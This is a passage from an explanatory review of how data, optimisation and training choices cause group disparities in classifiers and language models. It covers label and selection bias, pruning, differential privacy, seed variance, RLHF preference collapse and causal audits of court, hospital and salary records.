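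Low separability does not always protect patients. If the true probability is 55%, the average after mislabelling is about 48%, and the learner misses the disease in both groups. Because this harms both groups equally, an auditor who looked only for disparities would not detect the problem.

The networks behaved roughly as this calculation predicts. No pair with a separability below 0.9 showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the correctly labelled group was mostly unharmed. In the pair with the highest separability, however, the correctly labelled group also lost accuracy. Jones and colleagues think that the network had learned a separate rule for each sex, and so had fewer examples to learn each rule from.

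They also froze the trained networks and retrained only the last layer to predict the patient's group. Networks trained on damaged labels encoded more information about the group when the images contained more of it, while networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between the two. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, likewise found that biased labels affect how separable the groups are inside a network that outlines structures in images.

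The figure of 0.9 is only a rough guide. All six pairs above it are chest X-rays, and all five below it are pictures of skin or retinas. These datasets also differ in size and difficulty, so separability may not explain all of the difference between the two groups. A better test would vary separability within a single dataset.

### Wrong labels compared with missing people

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used seven datasets, five of them tables of personal records. They removed, one at a time, the features most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, and relabelled a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative. The wrong labels widened the gap between the groups less as more of these features were removed. This supports the separability explanation without relying on a comparison between X-rays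 and photographs.

They also compared wrong labels with people missing from the data. The table gives the difference between the groups' true positive rates (the share of positive cases that the model identifies), averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Separability (AUC) | Gap, original data (points) | Gap, group absent from training | Gap, 20% of positives relabelled | Gap, all positives relabelled |
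|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income (sex) | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| NIH, chest X-rays (sex) | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin conditions (skin type) | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| COMPAS, reoffending (race) | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Folktables, employment (race) | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

In the Adult data, relabelling a fifth of the women with high incomes did as much damage as leaving all women out of the training data. In COMPAS and Folktables, where separability is low, the wrong labels also reduced the true positive rate of the group whose labels were correct, so the gaps there are small partly because the rate fell for both groups. In the skin photographs, the gap was significantly larger after 20% relabelling even though separability was just under 0.9, which is another reason not to treat 0.9 as a limit.

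Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised under-representation. This seems right for these datasets, but the effect of under-representation probably depends on how similar the groups are. For example, a model trained only on men can learn to detect heart attacks in women if the same rule works for both, but not if heart attacks look different in women.

They also suggest that leaving the disadvantaged group out entirely can be better when labels are slightly biased, but the evidence for this is weaker. With 20% of positives relabelled, leaving the group out reduced the gap in six of eight comparisons, but the reduction exceeded the standard deviation in only one.

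More label bias can have a disproportionate effect. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compares a method for choosing training examples with ordinary training on a set of face photographs. With ordinary training, when label bias rose from 20% to 40%, the gap in error rates rose from 9 to 29 points and accuracy fell from 85% to 77%.

### Why selection bias behaves differently

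People can also be missing from the data in a way that depends on their outcome. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) starts from an imagined fair world and compares two ways of distorting it. Label bias changes some people's labels, and selection bias removes some people from the data.

Suppose that half of the men and half of the women have a strong résumé. In each sex, 80% of those with a strong résumé and 20% of the rest are suitable for a job, so half are suitable overall. Raters then mislabel half of the suitable women as unsuitable. This does not change the women's résumés, so the correct model, which gives everyone their true probability of being suitable, still has an average prediction of 50% for each sex on the biased data.

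Now suppose half of the suitable women are missing instead. Most of the missing women had strong résumés, so the share of women in the data who have one falls from 50% to 40%. The correct model's average prediction for these women is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%, compared with 50% for the men. A developer who forces the averages to be equal on these data will give women scores that are too high.

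Favier and colleagues use this difference to explain the results of an earlier simulation by Wick and colleagues. In that simulation, models trained to have equal approval rates moved closer to the fair world under label bias but overshot it under selection bias. A model trained the same way, but with approval rates measured on an undistorted, unlabelled sample, did well in both cases. Favier and colleagues' own simulations showed a similar contrast for adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to keep a second model from inferring the protected attribute.

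Their theory was less successful with reweighing, which gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label. The theory predicted that reweighing would work well against selection bias, but it did not. They suspect this was because they used random forests, which may respond weakly to weights.

### Simulated brains with a known shortcut

A researcher using real images never knows what other biases they contain. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, therefore simulated 2,002 brain scans by deforming a template. About half had a deformation that represented a disease. In one version of the dataset, 70% of the diseased brains and 30% of the healthy ones also had a second deformation, next to the diseased region. In another version, the second deformation was on the opposite side of the brain,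 and in a third there was none. The simulated people were otherwise identical across the three versions, and the researchers trained the network on each version from the same five seeds.

Without the second deformation, the network detected the disease in about 85% of the diseased brains in each group. When the second deformation was next to the diseased region, the network detected the disease in 94% of the diseased brains with the deformation and 74% of those without it. The gap in false positive rates (how often the network called healthy brains diseased) also widened by 20 points. When the second deformation was on the opposite side, the gaps in true and false positive rates widened by 17 and 12 points, respectively.

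The test images contained the same 70/30 pattern, so using the shortcut improved the network's overall test accuracy, which rose from 85% to 88% when the deformation was nearby. The best predictor would also use the shortcut, so much of this disparity belongs to the objective term, not the training term. But the deformation was equally informative in both places, so the distant one probably had a smaller effect because it was harder for the network to use, although the nearby one may also have altered the appearance of the diseased region.

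### Removing most of a network's weights

*Pruning* removes weights from a network to make it smaller and faster. It is a convenient way to vary the training because the data stay the same and overall accuracy hardly changes. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 networks to detect blond hair in CelebA. Blond women make up 14% of the training photographs and blond men 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights during training reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%.

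They reported that the false positive rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for women, and concluded that pruning amplifies bias against under-represented groups. Those are relative increases, and the pattern is less clear in the rates themselves.

| | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Non-blond people called blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
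| Blond people missed | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The 50% increase for men is half a percentage point. The share of blond people that the network missed rose more for women than for men, so pruning slightly narrowed the gap on this measure. The full network already missed most blond men, a much larger disparity than any that pruning added. The experiment shows that a small change in overall accuracy can hide larger changes within groups, but whether the disparity grew depends on the measure.

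Later results are mixed too. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), which studied the same photographs, reports that longer training led to higher accuracy and less bias. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) tests distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. On the Adult data, the small model had a larger gap in error rates between races (49 points, up from 43) and a smaller one between the sexes (8 points, down from 9). Some of the racial groups were tiny (the minimum was 20 people in the test data), so the change in the racial gap may be noise.

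Most recent work on compression concerns language and speech models. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons that found pruning riskier than quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, and a study of speech models in which one form of pruning reduced bias. According to *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), a small average change in a language model's stereotyping can hide large changes in opposite directions for different groups, and which group changes most depends on the model and the test. This later work therefore supports the 2020 warning about averages more than it supports the claim that compression consistently hurts minorities.

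### The unequal cost of privacy

Differentially private training protects individual records, usually by changing each step of stochastic gradient descent. It *clips* each example's gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a set size, and then adds random noise to the total.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested the two changes separately and together. They trained a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Its accuracy on 8s was

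- 97% with ordinary training,
- 93% with clipping alone,
- 93% with noise alone, and
- 77% with both.

The full private method reduced accuracy on the digit 2, which had about 6,000 examples, only from 99% to 98%. A typical batch of 256 examples contained only two or three 8s. Their gradients were large because the network had not yet learned the digit, so clipping shrank them the most. The noise could then drown out what remained. Training for longer did not close the gap.

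*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) describes an even larger contrast, with a loss of 7 points on well-represented classes and 68 on a rare one. But in two datasets of personal records, the minority did not always lose more. Group size is therefore not the only factor, and a large group can also lose accuracy if its examples are complex enough to produce large gradients.

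By 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues had suggested that the problem mostly came from reusing settings chosen for ordinary training, such as the learning rate. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested this on six datasets, trying up to 384 combinations of settings on each. With settings chosen for ordinary training, privacy reduced overall accuracy on all six datasets and significantly widened the accuracy gap on four. Choosing the settings for private training narrowed the gap on three datasets, but eliminated privacy's effect on the gap only on COMPAS.

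The 2025 results therefore confirm that privacy can reduce performance more for some groups than for others, but not that it always does. In one of the four datasets where the gap widened, the groups were people with and without glasses, and in another they were two handwritten digits. The result also depended on the measure. In the Adult data, privacy widened the gap between the sexes in accuracy but not in AUC. Demelius and colleagues add that even when only the algorithm changes, its effect depends on the data. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis, likewise attributes the unequal drop in performance to clipping, imbalanced data and differences between the groups' features.

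### Models that are too simple

*Regularisation* techniques, such as a penalty on large weights, keep a model simple so that it does not memorise noise. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, studied the effect of regularisation using data on 5,000 simulated college applicants. Their *underestimation score* is the share of a disadvantaged group that the model admits, divided by the share admitted in the data. If 20% of the group were admitted in the data and the model admits 15%, the score is 0.75.

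Stronger regularisation made the underestimation worse in all four types of model whose regularisation they could adjust, including neural networks and decision trees. Having fewer admitted applicants also made it worse. They also added noise to the applicants' test scores, which increased underestimation too. The noise changes the best predictor, so some of that effect belongs in the objective term, whereas excessive regularisation prevents the model from reaching the best predictor without changing it.

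Among the other training changes discussed earlier, margin-control losses helped the worst-served group, while larger networks helped in some cases and widened the gap in others.

### Changing nothing but the seed

Even when the data, network and settings are the same, the disparity can vary from run to run. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six versions of a speech-recognition system that differed only in their random seed. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied 2.7 times as widely across the runs as you would expect from the uncertainty interval calculated from a single run. That interval reflects only the choice of test speakers, so it misses the variation from training.

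The same experiment varied how much the system compressed its input. In 23 of 30 comparisons, the seed produced more variation in the disparity than compression did. This is a reason to distrust comparisons of one compressed model with one uncompressed model, like the distillation result above. Hooker and colleagues trained 30 models at each level of pruning to avoid this problem.

Work on classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research by Ganesh and colleagues that found substantial variation in group fairness between training runs. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) make use of such variation by developing ways to search a set of almost equally accurate models for the fairest. A developer who does this should check the chosen model on new data, since the best of many models on one test set may have scored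 well by chance.

### Four hundred engineers

People choose the data and the training settings, so their biases could also affect the model. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran a field experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were on a university training course, and 60 were freelancers. Each engineer built a program to predict people's mathematical ability from personal details like those on a job application. The programs then made a total of 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 new people whose scores on a standardised test were known.

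The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- The first received training data with realistic sample selection problems.
- The second received data without those problems.
- The third received the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for sample selection.

Within each group, they also randomised the engineers' financial or other performance incentives. To test for discrimination, they had the programs evaluate pairs of people who were identical except for their sex.

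Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. But a third of the benefit of better data came through the engineers, who worked longer and responded more to incentives when their data were good. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less variable rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most of those who received it did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

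Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But two men's errors were more likely to resemble each other, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

This is good evidence that data can matter more than who writes the program, but weaker evidence about data and optimisation in general. The engineers could choose their own algorithms, and the experiment did not randomly assign loss functions, thresholds or training times. Also, the test scores were objective, so the flaw in the data was in who was included. Biased ratings might have had a larger or smaller effect.

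### Why the blame has no unique division

Better data made the engineers' effort more productive, so the effect of one factor depended on the other. When factors interact like this, there may be no single correct figure for how much of a disparity each one caused.

Suppose a model has a 20-point accuracy gap, but only if the minority is small *and* training is short:

| | Long training | Short training |
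|---|---|---|
| Large minority | 0 | 0 |
| Small minority | 0 | 20 |

If a developer starts with a large minority and long training, shrinking the minority creates no gap, but then shortening the training creates a gap of 20 points. Training length therefore looks responsible for the whole gap. If the developer shortens the training first, the minority's size looks responsible for all of it. If the developer instead starts from the model with the gap, either collecting more minority data or training for longer removes all 20 points. Each factor then accounts for 100% of the gap, and the shares add up to 200%.

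The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages over the possible orders and assigns 10 points to each factor. This is a reasonable convention if someone needs shares that add up to 100%. But a developer who relied on these shares could expect longer training to remove only half of the gap, when it would remove all of it.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digits come close to this pattern:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Private training |
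|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 (about 6,000 examples) | 99% | 98% |
| Digit 8 (500 examples) | 97% | 77% |

Compared with the 99% in the first cell, accuracy is 1 point lower for the common digit under private training and 2 points lower for the rare digit under ordinary training. For the rare digit under private training, it is 22 points lower, so 19 of those points appear only when both conditions are present. The comparison is imperfect because an 8 may be harder to read than a 2. Clipping and noise also interact. Each alone reduces accuracy on 8s by 4 points, but together they reduce it by 20, so removing either one from the private method would recover 16 points.

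The sum used earlier for the hiring model avoids this ambiguity by fixing an order, from ability to ratings to the best predictor to the trained model. In the invented two-by-two example, it puts all 20 points in the training term because a perfect model would have no gap. More data on the minority would still remove those 20 points, so a large training term does not show that the algorithm, rather than the data, caused the gap.

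The share of bias attributed to each factor also depends on how much each factor varies in the experiment. If every dataset had a large minority, training time would appear to have no effect. If Cowgill and colleagues had given the engineers data with a milder sampling problem, the data would probably have accounted for less of the bias, even if the same engineers had written the same kinds of program.

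## Evidence from the training of language models

Researchers could afford to train dozens of copies of the classifiers in the previous experiments, changing one thing at a time. Large language models usually cost too much for that, so some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training, called *checkpoints*. A researcher can run the same bias test on every checkpoint and see when the score changes. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) made this much easier with *Pythia*, releasing 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, all trained on public text in a known order.

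In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. In *fine-tuning*, it learns from a smaller set of instructions paired with good answers. In *preference training*, it learns to produce the kind of answer people choose over alternatives. Fine-tuning and preference training are part of *post-training*.

Every stage of a language model's training has its own data and its own loss function, so a bias that arises in pre-training or preference training could come from the data or the optimisation. Knowing the stage at which a bias arose therefore narrows down the possible causes but is not enough to identify the cause.

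### When the stereotypes appear

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, including some from three sizes of the OLMo 2 model. They mainly used two collections of paired sentences, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. In some pairs, the sentences describe the same group differently, for example calling people in Italy "lazy" or "diligent". In others, the description stays the same but the group changes, for example from old people who can't learn new tricks to young people who can't. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for length. A score of 50% is supposed to mean no overall preference.

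The score does not reflect the size of each preference, so a model that assigned every stereotyped sentence a probability only 1% higher than its partner's would score 100%.

The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores for the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion parameters. Mid-training is a short phase between pre-training and post-training.

| Score (%) | Untrained | 0.5% of pre-training | 6.8% of pre-training | End of pre-training | End of mid-training | After post-training |
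|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,677 pairs | 46.1 | 54.9 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Gender | 56.9 | 59.7 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 62.2 | 65.6 |
| Race | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 56.3 |
| Religion | 20.7 | 34.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| Sexual orientation | 28.0 | 40.9 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 48.4 | 40.9 |

Yahia and colleagues conclude that the model acquired its bias in the first 6.8% of pre-training. About two thirds of the rise in bias happened within the first 0.5%, or about 21 billion tokens. The larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, also acquired their bias early.

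Post-training left the overall score almost unchanged, but the scores for separate categories moved in different directions. The gender score rose by about 3 points, while the race score fell by 4 and the sexual orientation score by nearly 8. The drop for sexual orientation is a change in only 7 of 93 pairs, so it may not mean much.

The first column gives a reason to distrust the benchmark. An untrained model has learned nothing about religion, yet it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in only 21% of the religion pairs, probably because it gives every token about the same probability, so the length adjustment favours whichever sentence has longer tokens. The trained model's 43% is therefore poor evidence that it leans against religious stereotypes. The untrained score isn't a safe baseline either, because training probably also weakens this effect of token length.

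### Stereotypes and word co-occurrence

Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are frequent word patterns, and learning such patterns is how a model begins to predict text. To test this, they estimated how often the words in each pair occur near each other in samples of the training text. Their measure for a group word u and a descriptive word v is *pointwise mutual information*:

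PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Here P(u, v) measures how often u and v occur within 40 words of each other. If "lazy" occurs near a group's name four times as often as chance would predict, the PMI is 2. If "diligent" occurs near it exactly as often as chance would predict, the PMI is 0, and the difference of 2 is the text's bias towards the stereotype.

At each checkpoint, they tested whether the model favours the stereotype most in the same pairs as the text does, after controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation before training. It was consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards, in both OLMo 2 and Pythia and on both benchmarks, and post-training largely preserved it.

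This supports the causal account, in which the model inherits stereotypes from its training text. But the evidence is only correlational, because nobody altered the text, and it compares rankings instead of sizes. A model could double the strength of every stereotype in its data without changing the ranking. Some models do seem to exaggerate stereotypes. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports that Thaler and colleagues found that an earlier OLMo model amplified the links between gender and occupation in its pre-training text.

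In 2023, Biderman and colleagues retrained models on the last 7% or 21% of pre-training, after changing pronouns in the text so that most were feminine instead of masculine. This reduced bias on a gender-bias benchmark. Because the rest of the training stayed the same, this intervention is more direct evidence that the text causes some of the bias than any correlation would be.

It also complicates the finding that models acquire bias early. If changing the last 7% of the text can reduce a stereotype, a stereotype learned in the first 7% can still be changed later. The scores may level off because the later text contains the same patterns as the earlier text. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pre-training, but that doesn't follow from the timing alone.

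### Ten seeds and 25 data recipes

Yahia and colleagues also compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed. The overall scores varied little, with standard deviations of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The variation between seeds may not be evidence that chance can give a model a prejudice about appearance. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs on the subject, so the range of scores amounts to a difference of 14 pairs. If every model had chosen at random on every pair, with a 57% chance of favouring the stereotype to match the average score, the standard deviation would have been about 5.8 points, and the actual figure was 5.9. The seed may only have changed the result on a few pairs, different in each model, where the two sentences scored almost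 equally.

The next comparison was an intervention on the data. It used 25 models with 1 billion parameters, whose developers had kept the architecture and the amount of training the same but varied the mixture of text. The effects were inconsistent:

- Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions.
- Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection of text and lowered it by 1.85 for another.
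- On StereoSet, a mixture of 75% of one collection and 25% of another scored 63.5%, although the two collections scored 61.9% and 61.0% separately.

With only one model per recipe, the random seed could account for many of these differences. If the larger models vary as much as the ten Pythia models, two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds would typically differ by 1 or 2 points on CrowS-Pairs.

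One difference is probably too large to explain this way, even though it is among the most extreme of many comparisons. When the developers used a classifier that favours educational text to keep only the top 3% of a web collection called DCLM-Baseline, the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 59.2% to 52.0%. The StereoSet score fell by only 2 points. The choice of text can therefore change the score on one benchmark substantially, but these results would not have helped a developer predict which choices would matter.

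### Swapping activations between models

Similar scores before and after post-training don't prove that the same internal process produces them. Yahia and colleagues investigated this with *activation patching*, which changes a model's internal calculations while it processes a sentence. An *activation* is the set of numbers that the model computes for one token at one layer. They ran each pair of sentences three times:

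1. In the clean run, they recorded every activation and measured the preference for the stereotype, defined as the difference between the two sentences' average log-probabilities per token.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the word for the group, which weakened the preference.
3. In the patched run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation.

The share of the lost preference that the activation recovers is

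(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

For gender in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the preference was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted run. Restoring the group word's activation at the first layer raised it to about 0.21, recovering 70% of the drop. After post-training, the recovery was 69%.

They repeated this for gender, race and profession in models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from three families, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. At every layer, the recovery before and after post-training differed by at most 0.17. They also put clean activations from the model before post-training into the model after it, and vice versa. At the first layer, these worked almost exactly as well as the model's own activations. The strength of the preferences changed modestly. It fell by 2% to 4% for race in all three families, whereas for profession it rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and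 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

This is good evidence that post-training left the process largely intact, but it is not very surprising, because post-training had barely changed the weights. The typical cosine similarity between corresponding weight matrices was between 0.987 and 0.9999 (1 means that they point in the same direction), so one model's activations were likely to work in the other.

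The noise also removed only about 40% of the gender preference in OLMo 2. Some of the rest may be unrelated to gender, because the stereotyped word may simply be more common than its alternative. Patching also intervenes on a finished model, so it can locate the activations on which a preference depends, but it cannot identify what in the training created the preference.

### Two pretrained models and two instruction datasets

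Combining different pretrained models with different instruction datasets allows a more direct comparison of the two training stages. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds. Biases that come from the instructions should be similar across models fine-tuned on the same dataset, while biases that come from pre-training should be similar across models with the same pretrained base.

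They studied 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of reasoning, not unequal treatment of social groups. An example is the *framing effect*, in which a treatment sounds better when described by its 90% survival rate than by its 10% death rate. They scored a model on each bias by comparing its answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. A positive score means the model shows the usual human bias.

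The table gives average scores for two of the biases. The framing effect depended mainly on the pretrained model, while *loss aversion* (giving losses more weight than equal gains) depended mainly on the instructions.

| Average score | Tulu-2 instructions | Flan instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Framing effect, OLMo | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Framing effect, T5 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion, OLMo | 0.19 | −0.09 |
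| Loss aversion, T5 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's bias scores as the coordinates of a point and grouped the points in three ways. The *silhouette score* measures how much closer points are to their own group than to the other one, with 1 meaning perfect separation and values near 0 meaning almost none. The score was 0.104 when the points were grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when grouped by instructions, and 0.014 when grouped at random.

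Pre-training therefore mattered more, and the same pattern appeared in six models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. But models with the same pretrained base were only about 11% closer to one another than to the rest. Chance also had a large effect on some biases. For OLMo fine-tuned on Tulu-2, the status-quo bias score was −0.53 with one random seed and 0.27 with another.

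The design cleanly tests the effect of the instructions, since the same pretrained model received both datasets. It tests pre-training less cleanly, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in their training text, and any of these differences could explain the larger effect. The fine-tuning was also lighter than usual, because Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Heavier fine-tuning might have had more influence, since the share of the bias attributed to each factor depends on how much the experiment varies that factor.

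The results provide little evidence about social bias. Stereotyping was one of the 32 biases, but it averaged between −0.06 and 0.02 in all four combinations, so there was almost no bias to attribute to either stage.

### How preference training can distort outputs

Preference training gives the optimisation account its best argument in this area. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, prove that the standard method can distort a model's answers even when its data on people's preferences are perfect. The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains the model to maximise

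average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The reward is higher for answers that people prefer. The second part is a penalty for changing the model's probabilities too much, and β sets its strength. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). The standard method also assumes that people prefer one answer to another with odds of e^(difference in reward). For any two answers, it follows that

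odds after training = odds before training × (odds that people prefer it)^(1/β)

Suppose a model that writes stories makes the doctor a man 80% of the time, which is odds of 4. If 60% of people prefer the version with a man, the odds of that preference are 1.5. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds to give 6, so the trained model makes the doctor a man about 86% of the time, which is higher than both the model's original 80% and the 60% of people who preferred a man.

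| Share of people who prefer a man | Doctor is a man after training, β = 1 | Doctor is a man after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 73% | 6% |

In the middle row, people have no preference, so training does not change the starting model's bias. With the weaker penalty in the last column, the model almost always gives the answer that a modest majority prefers, whichever answer that is. With no penalty, it always gives the more popular answer, even if only 51% of people prefer it, which Xiao and colleagues call *preference collapse*. The same thing happened in the hiring-test example, where the best predictor under zero-one loss passed every mathematician.

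This distortion comes from the objective term, because even a perfectly trained model would have it. But the starting odds of 4 come from earlier training, so the two accounts describe successive steps. A stereotype learned from text can survive or grow during preference training, because the formula multiplies it by people's preferences rather than replacing it.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a different penalty, meant to make the model's probabilities match people's preferences. It reduced their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 in OPT-1.3B. Before preference training, both models often gave almost all the probability to one of two sampled answers, which is the condition for collapse. Much of this imbalance may have come from length, since a longer answer is nearly always less probable. Xiao and colleagues did not test stereotypes, and matching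 people's preferences would not remove a stereotype that those people share.

### Which gender the model assumes

Gadhia and colleagues looked for such shifts in the stories that a model writes. They compared checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B taken after pre-training, fine-tuning, preference training, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Each checkpoint wrote stories about people in 15 occupations. When the prompt did not mention gender, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning as after pre-training, 2.77 times as high after preference training, and 3.14 times as high after reinforcement learning. If a model wrote about women half the time, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise that share to 76%.

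The overall proportion of women rose, but the stereotypes persisted, with secretaries still far more likely than carpenters to be women. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the proportion of women in the models' writing was higher than in American employment figures. The fine-tuning data don't obviously explain this, because feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones and the occupations appeared mostly in connection with men.

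The two studies measured different things, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding that post-training changes little. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to prewritten sentences. They also tried BBQ, a benchmark in which the model answers questions, but early checkpoints often gave no valid answer. The two smaller OLMo 2 models also still favoured particular answer letters after post-training, which can push the bias score towards zero whatever the model has learned.

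The evidence that training caused the rise in female characters is weaker than the steady increase suggests. The pretrained model cannot follow instructions, so it was given the opening of a story to continue, while the later models were asked to write one. The first and largest increase may therefore be partly due to the change in prompt. The later models were all given the same kind of prompt, but the differences between them are well within the margin of error.

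Comparing stories about men with stories about women avoids some of this problem, because the two prompts at each stage differed only in the stated gender. Stories about women were more varied in content after pre-training. Post-training made the stories about men much more varied but had little effect on those about women, so the stories about men ended up more varied. The change of prompt could still have affected the two groups differently. The experiment also did not vary the preference data or the penalty separately, so it does not show which part of post-training was responsible.

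All the language models in these experiments have 13 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of the leading commercial models generally don't publish intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers cannot check whether the same patterns hold in those models.

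## Causal audits of decisions about real people

The experiments so far compared models that researchers had trained for the purpose. Auditors can't run such experiments on decisions that a court, hospital or employer has already made, because the same defendant can't go through the same court again as a member of another race. They have only the records, from which they must estimate how much of a disparity each causal path produced.

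### Estimating a path from records

The usual method replaces the missing experiment with a prediction. To estimate the direct effect of race on an outcome, the auditor first fits a model f(a, w, c). It predicts the average outcome for people in group a who have mediators w, such as prior offences, and confounders c, such as age. The auditor then predicts each person's outcome twice, once with A set to 1 and once with A set to 0, leaving w and c as they are. The estimate in *Mind the Gap* is a weighted average of the differences over all n people:

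(1/n) × Σ [f(1, wᵢ, cᵢ) − f(0, wᵢ, cᵢ)] × P(A=0 | wᵢ, cᵢ) / P(A=0)

The last factor gives more weight to people whose records are typical of group 0, so the result is the average direct effect in that group. Plečko and Bareinboim give similar formulas for the indirect and spurious effects. They also recommend examining each person's term in the sum, because a modest average can come from large effects on a few people.

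The formula gives the right answer only if the effect is *identifiable*. Plečko and Bareinboim call an effect identifiable if it has the same value in every causal model consistent with the data and the auditor's assumptions. These assumptions are about the graph, hidden causes and overlap between the groups.

The auditor has to put each variable in the right place in the causal graph. For example, the contribution of chronic illness to a racial gap in deaths is spurious if the illness is a confounder and indirect if it is a mediator. Two of the audits below use records from the same Boston hospital but make different choices about this.

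There must also be no hidden common causes. In one of the simplified models of Berkeley, the university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, so the 14-point gap between men and women is entirely indirect. Suppose instead that the university ignores the department and admits the best-prepared 59% of men and the best-prepared 45% of women. If well-prepared applicants choose science in the right proportions, the records of sex, department and admission will be the same as before, although the whole gap is now direct. An auditor without data on preparation would calculate a direct effect of zero in both cases.

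Finally, the groups must overlap. If every defendant with a certain age and criminal record is Black, the data contain no white defendants to compare them with. The model f will still produce a number for white defendants with that age and record, but it will be an extrapolation.

### Courts, hospitals and salaries

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the method to three sets of real records. In the COMPAS case, they audit a program that courts had used. In the other two, they train their own models and imagine using one to help decide which patients should stay in a hospital's most acute care unit, and the other to help decide which new government employees should get a starting bonus.

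| | COMPAS | MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | Census 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | White and non-white | Black and white | Women and men |
| Outcome | Reoffending within two years | Death in hospital, or a stay of more than 10 days | Salary above $50,000 |
| Confounders | Age, sex | Age, sex, chronic illness | Age, race, nationality |
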